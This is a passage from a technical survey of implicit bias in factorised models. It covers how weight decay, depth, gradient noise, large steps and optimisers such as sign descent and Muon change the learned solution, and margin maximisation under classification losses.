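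For matrices the assumptions are stricter. For X = UUᵀ with symmetric commuting measurements and initialisation U = αI, Jacobs and colleagues obtain the entropy potential with α² replaced by α² exp(−2Λ). Decay can therefore move the bias from the largest nuclear norm to the smallest. Their general theorem does not quite apply, because the penalty ½ tr X is a function of X and not an independent output, but solving the flow directly gives the same result. For the products in attention they assume alignment, meaning that the singular vectors stay fixed and only the singular values change, which real training does not guarantee.

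The potential can also change during training for reasons other than regularisation. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) describes earlier work on momentum in which smaller values of one parameter give more balanced factors and sparser solutions. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), a study of the optimiser Muon, derives a conserved quantity and a mirror flow with rescaled time for products of two factors. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz have since studied other optimisers in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*.

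### Do the experiments show a changed geometry?

Jacobs and colleagues track the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm in transformers, which is lower when fewer singular values dominate. The ratio fell more under stronger weight decay, and they interpret this as a shift in the implicit bias. But the explicit penalty can lower the ratio by itself. In the example with singular values from 1 to 0.2, the penalty lowers it from 2.02 to 1.60 even if the factors stay balanced throughout. We therefore need to know what happens after the penalty is removed.

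Their clearest test uses a vector with 100 coordinates, five of them nonzero, and 40 random measurements. They trained x = mw from m = 0 and w = 1 for 100,000 steps with weight decay, then for another 100,000 without it. At a step size of 10⁻³, decay strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give total decays of 1, 10 and 100, or effective scales α of about 0.18, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Stronger decay brought the final solution closer to the true vector. As a control, they trained x directly with an ℓ1 penalty on the same schedule. Once the penalty stopped, x moved to the nearest solution in Euclidean distance and lost its sparsity. The factorised model, whose weight decay also favoured sparse solutions, kept that bias after the decay stopped. This parameterisation commutes, so the theory applies, except that training used finite steps.

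The matrix sensing experiment has a similar design. Jacobs and colleagues generated a matrix of rank 5 with nuclear norm 1, took random measurements and trained X = UUᵀ from U = 0.1·I for 5,000 steps of size 0.25. They compared:

- no decay,
- constant decay of 0.01 or 0.02,
- decay of 0.02 for the first 2,500 steps and none afterwards.

All runs reached a training error below 0.01, but only the run with the switch also reached a squared reconstruction error below 0.01. When the matrix entries were trained directly with an ℓ1 penalty and the penalty was then removed, the nuclear norm rose again to the level of a run without a penalty.

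The paper gives the time of the switch as 625 in the text but 675 in a figure caption. The step count supports 625 (2,500 × 0.25). The total decay is then 12.5, which would correspond to starting at U = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷·I. However, the theorem does not guarantee this correspondence, because the random measurement matrices do not commute. A run from that small start without decay would have tested the prediction directly, but the paper's comparisons do not include one.

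The transformer experiments are harder to interpret. Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with AdamW, in some runs turning the decay off after epoch 150. They ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly:

| Weight decay | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
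|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 71.08 | 52.38 |
| 0.1 throughout | 71.76 | 54.95 |
| 0.2, then off | 73.66 | 56.70 |
| 0.02 throughout | 74.58 | 57.05 |
| 0.01 throughout | 75.05 | 57.33 |
| 0.02, then off | 75.24 | 57.78 |

On ImageNet, the runs with a switch do better than the runs at half strength by 1.90 and 0.19 percentage points, with the same total decay. But the half-strength runs still have a penalty at the end of training, and in this table less decay always gives higher accuracy. Removing a harmful penalty could therefore explain the improvement without any lasting change in the bias.

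The same problem affects their experiment with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a trainable product of two thin matrices to its fixed weights. One matrix starts at zero and the other at random values, so the factors are unequal. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a small collection of Shakespeare for 500 steps, and compared keeping the weight decay on throughout with switching it off after 200 steps. With a decay of 1.0, the validation loss was 3.44 when the decay stayed on, 3.42 when it was switched off, and 3.43 when it stayed on at half strength. With a decay of 0.2, the losses were 3.43, 3.41 and 3.42. Each loss is an average over only two runs. The total decay also differs, since 200 steps at full strength amount to less than 500 at half strength.

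The step size was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and momentum of 0.9 makes the effective steps about ten times larger. If the weight decay passes through the momentum, as is usual with this optimiser, a decay strength of 1.0 adds up to about 0.4 over 200 steps, which we estimate leaves 45 per cent of the initial imbalance. A strength of 0.2 leaves about 85 per cent. The run with a strength of 0.2 had the lowest loss of all, even though its factors stayed almost as unequal as at the start.

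A sharper test would change only the factors at the switch. One could keep the product X, write it as a new pair of factors with the original imbalance, and continue training from both pairs without decay. The two runs would start with the same predictions and the same ratio of norms, so any later difference would come from the factors.

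## Depth, noise, step size and other optimisers

Weight decay makes the factors more equal, which moves the bias towards low nuclear norm. Gradient noise and large steps can also make them more equal, even without a penalty in the loss. Adding factors or changing the optimiser instead alters how strongly X responds to the gradient at each size.

### Higher powers

Let x = uᴰ − vᴰ with D of at least 3, and start every coordinate of u and v at α. Gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = −Dgᵢuᵢ^(D−1), so uᵢ^(2−D) changes at the rate D(D−2)gᵢ. With μᵢ again standing for minus the time integral of gᵢ, the solutions are

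uᵢ^(2−D) = α^(2−D) − D(D−2)μᵢ and vᵢ^(2−D) = α^(2−D) + D(D−2)μᵢ.

Both must stay positive, so |μᵢ| can never reach M = α^(2−D)/(D(D−2)). In terms of M,

xᵢ = αᴰ[(1 − μᵢ/M)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + μᵢ/M)^(−D/(D−2))].

The parameterisation is separable, so there is a potential R with ∇R(x) = μ. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the flow fits the data, it reaches the solution that minimises R among those that fit. They also prove that for every D, as for D = 2, this solution approaches the one with minimum ℓ1 norm as α → 0 and the one with minimum ℓ2 norm as α → ∞.

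What changes is how soon the ℓ1 end is reached. An ℓ1 norm has the same slope at every positive xᵢ. For D = 2 the slope of R is about ¼ ln(xᵢ/α²), which keeps growing with xᵢ. For larger D it levels off at M, because once xᵢ is well above αᴰ, the slope is about M(1 − α^(D−2) xᵢ^(−1+2/D)). Integrating gives

R(x)/M ≈ ‖x‖₁ − (D/2) α^(D−2) Σᵢ |xᵢ|^(2/D).

At depth D = 3, the correction to the ℓ1 norm shrinks as a power of α, rather than as 1/ln(1/α) as it does at D = 2. In 1,000 dimensions, agreement with the ℓ1 norm within 10 per cent requires α below about 0.03 for D = 3, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for D = 2. Agreement within 1 per cent requires α below about 0.003 for D = 3, compared with 10⁻³⁸ for D = 2.

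In the running example x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, starting at α = 0.1 leads to (0.006, 0.997) for D = 3 and (0.097, 0.952) for D = 2. Part of this difference arises because α³ is smaller than α². If both models instead start with uᴰ = 0.01, D = 3 reaches (0.041, 0.980), which is still closer to (0, 1) than the D = 2 result.

The limit doesn't depend on D, which is surprising because a penalty on ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² would become a penalty on Σ|xᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparsity more strongly than the ℓ1 norm. The same sum appears in the formula for R, but with a minus sign. Among solutions with equal ℓ1 norm, gradient flow from a small initialisation therefore favours the one whose entries are most even in size, as it does for D = 2.

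The faster approach to the ℓ1 norm requires longer training. A coordinate stays negligible until |μᵢ| is close to M, and M grows as a power of 1/α. For D = 3, the second coordinate of the running example is delayed by about 1/(12α), which is 8.3 for α = 0.01 and 83,000 for α = 10⁻⁶. For D = 2, the delays were 0.58 and 1.7.

### Products of several matrices

Now let X = W_D ⋯ W₂W₁, and suppose the factors start balanced, meaning that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for every neighbouring pair. Gradient flow preserves this relation, as it does for two factors. Multiplying out XXᵀ and replacing each inner product WⱼWⱼᵀ by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ gives XXᵀ = (W_D W_Dᵀ)ᴰ. The products to the left and right of each factor are therefore fractional powers of XXᵀ and XᵀX, and the chain rule gives

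dX/dt = −Σⱼ (XXᵀ)^((D−j)/D) ∇L(X) (XᵀX)^((j−1)/D), with j running from 1 to D.

Let σ be a singular value of X with singular vectors p and q. Since unit vectors can only turn, the change in σ is pᵀ(dX/dt)q. Each term of the sum contributes the same power of σ, so

dσ/dt = −D σ^(2−2/D) pᵀ∇L(X)q.

This is the singular-value equation of Arora and colleagues. The factor in front is 1 for D = 1 and 2σ for D = 2. As D grows, the exponent of σ approaches 2, so small singular values respond even more weakly relative to large ones.

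They work through the case of a single measurement, and the running example shows the effect. Both x₁ and x₂ start at αᴰ. By the time x₂ reaches 1, x₁ has grown from α² to about α with two factors, but only from α³ to about 8α³ with three, and from α⁴ to about 4α⁴ with four.

Arora and colleagues extend the commuting theorem to products of any number D of factors, under the same assumptions and with all factors starting at αI, so the limit again has minimum nuclear norm. They also show that the limit need not minimise the Schatten quasi-norm Σσᵢ^(2/D), which weight decay on the factors would minimise. They choose commuting measurements for which the limit is diag(1, 1, 0, …), but for which adding a small ε at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) still fits. This changes the eigenvalues 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum stays at 2, but the sum of their p-th powers falls for every p between 0 and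 1, so the limit is not even a local minimum of a Schatten quasi-norm.

The matrix completion experiments in the same paper suggest that depth matters, although the theorem alone suggests that it doesn't. Arora and colleagues completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with two, three and four full-size factors, setting both the step size and the standard deviation of the random start to 10⁻³. All depths recovered the matrix when many entries were known, as did nuclear-norm minimisation, but three or four factors gave a much lower error than two when few were known. With few known entries, factorised training also reached a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution but a higher nuclear norm, and the difference was larger for the deeper products. On 10,000 ratings from MovieLens, greater depth also gave solutions with fewer large singular values.

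They argue from this that no single norm or quasi-norm is likely to describe the bias. Li, Luo and Lyu later confirmed this for the nuclear norm with two factors by giving a counterexample. The effect of depth is harder to interpret, because the theorem is about the limit α → 0 while the experiments used a fixed starting scale. Dividing that scale by 2 and by 4 moved the two-factor results towards lower rank but left the three-factor results unchanged. Depth may therefore act partly by bringing training closer to its small-start limit, as it does for x = uᴰ − vᴰ. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that two-factor results might eventually match three-factor ones, but only at starting scales far below those in common use.

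The stepwise growth in rank also survives errors in the data. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, study gradient descent when we observe every entry of a symmetric target plus a perturbation. They prove that if the gaps between eigenvalues are large enough and the start, the steps and the perturbation small enough, there is still a period in which X has nearly the effective rank of the best low-rank approximation of the clean target. (Their effective rank is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value.)

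In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4 and 1 and α = 0.001, X was close to rank one between about t = 0.86 and t = 3.45. A perturbation whose largest singular value is 0.1 moves each eigenvalue by at most 0.1, so X is still close to rank one from about t = 0.89 to t = 3.14 at least. If the perturbation raises an eigenvalue from 0 to 0.1, that eigenvalue would appear in X only at about t = 35. Training past that time also fits the perturbation, so the result is a reason to stop early and does not concern the final solution.

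### Noise shrinks the effective scale

For x = u² − v², gradient flow keeps the product uᵢvᵢ at α², and this product sets the scale of the hyperbolic entropy. A finite step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies their product by

1 − 4η²gᵢ².

Each step therefore reduces the effective scale, unless the step is very large. With full gradients and small η, the total reduction is small because the sum of η²gᵢ² over a fixed training time is proportional to η. Stochastic gradient descent reduces the scale further because it estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen measurements at each step, which makes gᵢ fluctuate. Fluctuations in opposite directions cancel in the sum of the gᵢ but accumulate in the sum of their squares.

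Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculate the effect for a continuous-time model of this noise. They use n measurement vectors and the loss L = (1/4n) Σₖ rₖ², where rₖ is the error on measurement k. Let sᵢ be the average squared i-th entry of the measurement vectors. The solution minimises the hyperbolic entropy with α replaced in coordinate i by

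αᵢ = α exp(−2η sᵢ ∫₀^∞ L dt).

We can recover this formula from the product rule. With one measurement per step, the average of (2ηgᵢ)² is about 4η²Lsᵢ, since the average rₖ² is 4L. ln αᵢ² falls by this amount per step. Halving it gives the fall in ln αᵢ per step, and dividing by η then gives the rate per unit of time.

The noise thus acts like weight decay totalling 2ηsᵢ∫L dt, but it stops once x fits the data. Slower training makes the integral larger and so the effective scale smaller. Pesme and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for sufficiently small steps, the flow converges and, for small α, the integral is of order ‖x\*‖₁ ln(‖x\*‖₁/α²), where x\* is the minimum-ℓ1 solution.

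Their experiments used 40 random measurements of a vector with 100 coordinates, five of them nonzero. Stochastic descent recovered the vector better than full-batch descent with the same starting scale and step size. To test the explanation, they ran stochastic descent from α = 0.01 and calculated the effective scales from its recorded losses. Full-batch descent started from those scales reached nearly the same solution. This is good evidence that the change of scale accounts for the difference, at least in this model.

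Adding random errors to the labels during training strengthens the effect, because the variance of the errors adds to L in the integral. Too much label noise can slow recovery or prevent convergence.

### Large steps can help or hurt

In the formula of Pesme and colleagues, every coordinate shrinks by a similar amount if the sᵢ are similar. With large full-batch steps, the shrinkage can be very uneven, and then a smaller scale does not guarantee a sparser solution.

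Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse gradient descent with finite steps, with and without random batches. For any sequence of step sizes, if training converges to an exact fit, the solution minimises the hyperbolic entropy with the effective scales that result from all the steps. The starting point also shifts slightly, by at most order α² under mild conditions. They prove convergence for step sizes up to a fixed, nonzero threshold.

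As with unequal starting scales, a small effective scale αᵢ gives |xᵢ| a weight proportional to ln(1/αᵢ), so the potential penalises the coordinates whose scale fell most the most heavily. For random measurements of a sparse vector, the full gradient at the start is large mainly on the coordinates where the vector is nonzero. Large full-batch steps therefore put the heaviest penalty on the coordinates that training should find. The squared gradient from a single measurement has a similar average size in every coordinate, so stochastic descent reduces all the scales about equally.

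Their experiment used 20 measurements of a vector with 30 coordinates, three of them nonzero, and α = 0.1. Increasing the step size lowered the test error of stochastic gradient descent but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

The running example has only one measurement, so its descent is always full-batch. We ran gradient descent by hand on the loss ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)² with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. It ended at (0.113, 0.943), whereas gradient flow ends at (0.097, 0.952). The effective scales fell from 0.1 to about 0.090 for the first coordinate and 0.063 for the second. Although both scales fell, the solution is further from (0, 1) than gradient flow's because the second coordinate's scale fell more.

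Larger steps can also keep gradient descent from reaching a low nuclear norm. With step size η, it can generally settle at a solution only if the largest curvature of the loss in the parameters is at most 2/η there. For very small α, the curvature at a solution with non-negative coordinates is 4x₁ + 16x₂. This equals 16 at (0, 1), so gradient descent cannot settle there if η is above 0.125. With η = 0.15, a stable solution needs x₂ to be at most ⅔. Its nuclear norm is then at least 1.33, compared with 1.2 for the minimum-Frobenius solution.

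Training close to this limit is called the edge of stability. Even and colleagues observed that full-batch gradient descent first approached the sparse solution, then oscillated in that solution's nonzero coordinates, and finally drifted to a solution where the loss is less sharply curved. In stochastic gradient descent, the fluctuations were spread more evenly over the coordinates.

### Large steps balance two factors

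For a single product x = mw, the two updates are m − ηgw and w − ηgm. Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies m² − w² by 1 − η²g². Gradient flow would keep this difference constant, while finite steps of moderate size make the factors more equal. For matrices, a step adds

η²(VᵀGᵀGV − UᵀGGᵀU), with G = ∇L(X),

to the imbalance UᵀU − VᵀV. This need not shrink it in general.

Curvature also limits how unequal the factors can be at convergence. With the loss ½(mw − 1)², the curvature at a solution is m² + w². The solution m = 10, w = 0.1 is therefore stable only for a step size η up to about 0.02, while m = w = 1 is stable up to η = 1.

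*State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) proves what happens on both sides of this threshold. It builds on a result by Liang and Montúfar (2026), who found the exact boundary between convergence and divergence for two numbers when η is below 1. For example, with w = 0 and η = 0.5, almost every start converges if m² is below 7.5 and diverges if it is above.

Moon represents the distance from balance by a family of nested ellipses. Each step moves the factors into a smaller ellipse, so they either stop at a solution or approach the line m = w. The argument extends to a fully observed rank-one matrix whose largest singular value is 1:

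- If η is below 1, almost every start in an explicit region converges to a solution, which need not be balanced.
- If η is between 1 and √5 − 1, about 1.24, almost every start in the region approaches a balanced cycle of two points.

At η = 1.05, the product mw alternates between about 0.76 and 1.19 in this cycle. The factors become equal, but training never fits the target. Moon also notes that Wang and colleagues proved balancing in several other problems with large step sizes in 2022.

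The balancing can be too uneven to favour a sparse solution when there are several coordinates, as Even and colleagues found. Moon's problem has only one correct product, so we cannot use it to determine which of several solutions gradient descent tends to reach with large steps.

### Sign descent changes the potential

Many large models are trained with Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Without the averaging and the small constant ε in the denominator, only the sign of the gradient remains. Researchers therefore use sign descent, in which every parameter moves at the same speed, as a simple stand-in for Adam.

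*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, by Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, covers a family of methods that includes both gradient flow and sign descent. Each parameter with gradient h moves at velocity −sign(h)|h|^(q−1), where q = 2 is gradient flow and q = 1 is sign descent. For x = mw, the derivatives of |m|^q and |w|^q are equal, so

λ = |m|^q − |w|^q

stays constant. The speed of x contains the sum |m|^q + |w|^q, which equals √(λ² + 4|x|^q). The motion of x is therefore

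d/dt ∇R(x) = −sign(∇L)|∇L|^(q−1), where R″(x) = 1/√(λ² + 4|x|^q),

with each operation applied coordinate by coordinate.

For q = 2 the potential is the hyperbolic entropy, which approaches the ℓ1 norm as λ → 0. For q = 1, which is sign descent, the limit is ⅔Σ|xᵢ|^(3/2), which lies between the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm. With D balanced factors the power becomes 1 + 1/D, so under sign descent the potential approaches the ℓ1 norm only for very deep products.

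We cannot use even this potential to find where sign descent ends. The KKT argument needs ∇R(x) to change by combinations of the measurement vectors, and the signs of a gradient are generally not such a combination. In the running example, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), but its sign vector is a multiple of (1, 1). If both coordinates start with the same m and w = 0, they stay equal and end at (⅔, ⅔), whatever the starting scale. This solution does not minimise the nuclear norm, the Frobenius norm or ⅔Σ|xᵢ|^(3/2), whose minimum is at (2/9, 8/9).

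Weight decay also has a different effect under sign descent. With two balanced factors, AdamW-style decay acts on x like a penalty on |x|^(3/2). Unlike the ℓ1 norm, this penalty has zero slope at x = 0, so it doesn't push small values all the way to zero, but it still shrinks them by a larger fraction than large ones. This is compatible with the lower rank that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in attention layers trained with AdamW. When Jacobs and colleagues replaced the weights of an image classifier with products and trained it with AdamW, the weights became sparse only with very deep products and strong decay.

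### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, a more recent optimiser for large models, works on whole matrices. If the gradient of a factor has the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, Muon moves the factor along −PQᵀ, so all directions in the gradient count equally. (In practice it also uses momentum, which the analyses here leave out.)

This removes the mechanism by which gradient descent learns large singular values first. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compare several optimisers when we observe every entry of the target, the D factors are balanced, and their singular vectors already match those of the target. A singular value σ below its target σ\* then grows at these speeds:

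| Method | Speed of σ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | D σ^(2−2/D) (σ\* − σ) |
| Sign descent and Muon | D σ^(1−1/D) |
| K-FAC without damping | D (σ\* − σ) |

K-FAC uses an estimate of the curvature to correct each factor's gradient. Without damping, this cancels the effect of factorisation, so σ grows as it would if we trained the matrix entries directly, but D times faster.

Suppose the target singular values are 4 and 1 and both factors start at 0.001·I. Under gradient flow, the larger singular value is halfway to its target at about t = 1.9 and the smaller at about t = 6.9. Muon reverses this order because all the singular values of each factor grow at speed 1, so the product reaches the smaller target at t = 1 and the larger at t = 2.

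Muon grows small singular values faster than gradient descent does, but it also removes unnecessary ones faster. If the target for a singular value σ is zero, gradient descent on a product of two factors shrinks σ only as 1/t, while Muon brings it to zero in finite time. Sabanayagam and Lucey therefore reject a simple ranking of optimisers by the strength of their low-rank bias.

A simplified version of Adam, without running averages, behaves like sign descent where the gradient is much larger than ε and like gradient descent where it is much smaller. The value of ε, usually chosen for numerical stability, can therefore change which singular values are learned first. Shampoo, which rescales each step using accumulated past gradients, behaves like gradient descent at first and later lets small singular values catch up.

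In real training the singular vectors do not match at the start, but Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, find that under Muon they align early from a small random start, and the singular values then grow together. After alignment, Muon conserves √(UᵀU) − √(VᵀV) instead of the usual imbalance, so small starts still lead to nearly balanced factors. With a constant step size the factors end up oscillating around a solution, so the step size must shrink for them to converge. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations and experiments but do not prove it in full. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves convergence for matrix factorisation, starting from the scalar case.

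With Muon, balanced factors do not imply a low nuclear norm. In the matrix version of the running example, A = diag(1, 2) and both factors start at αI. The gradient with respect to each factor is a multiple of diag(1, 2). Muon replaces it with a multiple of the identity, so both factors remain equal multiples of the identity, and X ends at ⅔I for every α. The factors are exactly balanced, but X has nuclear norm 1.33, compared with a minimum of 1. No solution has a smaller largest singular value, because ⟨A, X⟩ is at most the nuclear norm of A, which is 3, times the largest singular value of X.

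*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) also distinguishes Muon's bias from nuclear-norm minimisation, but its theorems hold only locally and for matrices of fixed rank. How Muon compares with AdamW in practice depends on the problem. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026) tests matrix completion with targets of different condition numbers and factors of different widths, and describes Muon's advantage over AdamW in such problems as not immediately evident.

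## Classification and attention: the nuclear norm as a margin

In regression, training stops once X fits the data, and the starting scale has a lasting effect on where it stops. In classification, training never has to stop. Suppose each example is a matrix Aₙ with a label yₙ of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of ⟨Aₙ, X⟩. The exponential loss

L(X) = Σₙ exp(−yₙ⟨Aₙ, X⟩)

is positive for every finite X, and so is the logistic loss, which behaves in the same way when it is small. If some X classifies every example correctly, multiplying it by ever larger numbers brings the loss towards zero. Training therefore makes X grow without bound. The predictions depend only on the direction of X, so we ask which direction it approaches.

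The margin of X is the smallest of the numbers yₙ⟨Aₙ, X⟩. Doubling X doubles its margin, so we can only compare margins at a fixed norm. Maximising the margin at a fixed norm is equivalent, up to scaling, to finding the X of smallest norm with a margin of at least 1. The Frobenius and nuclear norms generally give different matrices X.

Gradient descent on the entries of X converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution under the Frobenius norm. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) for almost every separable dataset and any starting point. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−yₙ⟨Aₙ, X⟩), so the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate the gradient. X then approaches the direction of a non-negative combination of their matrices yₙAₙ, as the KKT conditions for minimising the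 Frobenius norm require.

### The argument for factors

For X = UVᵀ, the case for the nuclear norm has three steps:

1. The direction of (U, V) approaches a KKT point of the problem of minimising ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) subject to yₙ⟨Aₙ, UVᵀ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.
2. This KKT point is a global minimum of that problem.
3. At a global minimum, UVᵀ has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices with a margin of at least 1.

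The last step follows from the identity expressing the nuclear norm as a sum of squares, if the factors have enough columns. The first step is a theorem from Lyu and Li (2019), *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. It applies to every homogeneous model, meaning one where multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For two factors the power is 2. The theorem also requires that at some point in training the model classifies every example correctly, with a loss below 1.

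The main part of the proof is short. Let ε be the current loss, ρ² = ‖U‖² + ‖V‖², and qₙ = yₙ⟨Aₙ, UVᵀ⟩. Each qₙ is at least ln(1/ε), because exp(−qₙ) cannot exceed the whole loss. Homogeneity then gives

ρ dρ/dt = 2 Σₙ qₙ exp(−qₙ) ≥ 2ε ln(1/ε).

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters, which is at least (dρ/dt)². Combining the two gives

d/dt ln ln(1/ε) ≥ (dρ/dt)² / (ε ln(1/ε)) ≥ 2 d/dt ln ρ.

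So ln(1/ε)/ρ² never decreases. This ratio is a smoothed version of the margin per unit of squared parameter size, and it can stay constant only while the parameters keep the same direction. Lyu and Li use this to show that every limit of the direction is a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky, in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), proved that the direction does converge.

This step doesn't require commuting measurements or a small initialisation. But a KKT point only satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, and Lyu and Li warn that it need not be a global minimum.

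### One data point

With a single example (1, 2) labelled +1, the margin of x is x₁ + 2x₂. Gradient descent on x itself, starting from zero, moves along (1, 2), where the point with margin 1 is (0.2, 0.4). Of all points with margin 1, this one has the smallest Frobenius norm, about 0.447, but its nuclear norm is 0.6. The smallest nuclear norm is 0.5, at (0, 0.5).

Now let x = mw, coordinate by coordinate. The KKT conditions are

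m₁ = νw₁, w₁ = νm₁, m₂ = 2νw₂ and w₂ = 2νm₂

for some ν > 0. The first pair allows nonzero values only if ν = 1, and the second only if ν = ½, so one coordinate of x must be zero. The two possible solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and only the latter has the smallest nuclear norm.

Gradient flow can reach the worse one. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) starts both factors at (1, 0) in this example. Their second coordinates stay at zero, so x grows only along (1, 0). This direction is not even a local optimum, since for small s > 0 the point x = (1 − s, s/2) also has margin 1 but a nuclear norm of only 1 − s/2.

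If the second coordinate starts at any nonzero value, equal in m and w, the limit is (0, 1) instead, but convergence may be very slow. When m and w both start at (1, 0.001), the solution satisfies x₂ = 10⁻⁶x₁², so x₂ does not overtake x₁ until both reach a million. By then the loss is about exp(−3,000,000).

For matrices, let M = Σₙ νₙyₙAₙ, where the νₙ are the KKT multipliers. The KKT conditions for the factors are U = MV and V = MᵀU, so M has singular value 1 in every singular direction where X is nonzero. For X to have the smallest nuclear norm, M must also have no singular value above 1 in the other directions. The point (1, 0) fails this test because M is diag(1, 2) there, while (0, 0.5) passes with M = diag(½, 1). If M has a singular value above 1 in a direction where X is almost zero, the tiny component of X there grows faster than the rest and eventually overtakes it. A full-rank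 start should therefore normally avoid such points, although this is not a proof.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). They studied X = UUᵀ with square U and a full-rank start, and showed that the limit is a first-order stationary point, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that both U and the gradient converge in direction. They noted that every second-order stationary point of this problem is a global minimum, but did not prove convergence to the minimum nuclear norm.

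This instability also explains why the 4 × 4 counterexample from regression does not carry over directly to classification. In regression, the gradient vanishes once the rank-one matrix fits the data, so training stops even though a matrix of lower nuclear norm exists. In classification the gradient never vanishes, so a direction that is still small has unlimited time to grow.

Vardi and colleagues prove global optimality for some two-layer linear networks. For x = mw, the theorem requires every coordinate to be nonzero in the limiting direction. It therefore does not cover sparse solutions such as (0, 0.5), for which the nuclear norm is most interesting. They also prove global optimality for fully connected linear networks with one output, but in that case X is a vector, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal.

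With three or more factors, the second step can fail even when no coordinate is zero. Vardi and colleagues take the data point (1, 1) and start every factor at (1, 1). By symmetry, x keeps the direction (1, 1), so scaling it to margin 1 gives (½, ½). For three factors, minimising the size of the parameters means minimising Σ|xᵢ|^(2/3). This sum is about 1.26 at (½, ½) but 1 at (1, 0), although both points have nuclear norm 1.

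### The starting scale disappears very slowly

To see the effect of scale, let x = u² − v² with every coordinate of u and v starting at α. The gradient for our data point is again a multiple of (1, 2), so x follows the same path as in the running example:

x₁ = 2α² sinh(4λ) and x₂ = 2α² sinh(8λ).

Regression stops where x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. In classification, the loss at that point is still e⁻², or 0.135, so x keeps moving. The ratio x₁/x₂ equals 1/(2 cosh(4λ)). For every α, it falls from ½, which is the Frobenius-norm direction, towards 0, which is the nuclear-norm direction, as λ grows.

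But training always stops at some positive loss ε, where x₁ + 2x₂ = ln(1/ε). Since x is α² times a function of λ, the ratio depends only on ln(1/ε)/α². Solving for it gives:

| α | x₁/x₂ at loss 10⁻² | at loss 10⁻¹⁰ | at loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

Training to a loss of ε gives the same direction as the regression problem started at α√(2/ln(1/ε)). If α is 1, the loss has to reach about 10⁻⁸⁷ before the equivalent regression start falls to 0.1.

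Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, prove a general version for x = uᴰ − vᴰ with many data points. They let α grow while the final loss ε shrinks, and assume that the normalised solution has a limit:

- If ln(1/ε) grows more slowly than αᴰ, the limit has the smallest ℓ2 norm among vectors with margin at least 1.
- If αᴰ/ln(1/ε) tends to a positive constant, the limit minimises the potential from regression, with that constant in place of αᴰ.
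- If ln(1/ε) grows faster than αᴰ, the limit has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

The last two results need a stability condition: examples that end up beyond the margin must stay clearly beyond it throughout the later part of training, so that the same examples dominate the gradient. This condition can fail. For D > 2, by Lyu and Li's theorem, training leads to a stationary point of the ℓ_(2/D) problem, and the ℓ1 solution is often not one. In simulations with D = 3, Moroshko and colleagues saw x first approach the ℓ2 solution, then follow the predicted path for a while, then turn towards the ℓ_(2/3) solution.

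These results reconcile two theorems that seem to conflict. A large enough α keeps the model in the kernel regime at any fixed training time, but if α is fixed, the model eventually leaves that regime as training continues. The conflict does not arise with the squared loss, because at large α the whole training path stays close to the kernel model's.

Even small problems need an extremely low loss to get close to the limit. On three data points in three dimensions, with D = 2 and α = 1, Moroshko and colleagues needed a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to get close to the ℓ1 solution. With α = 100, x began to leave the ℓ2 solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Greater depth helps, because the ln(1/ε) needed for an error δ grows exponentially in 1/δ for D = 2 but only polynomially for D > 2.

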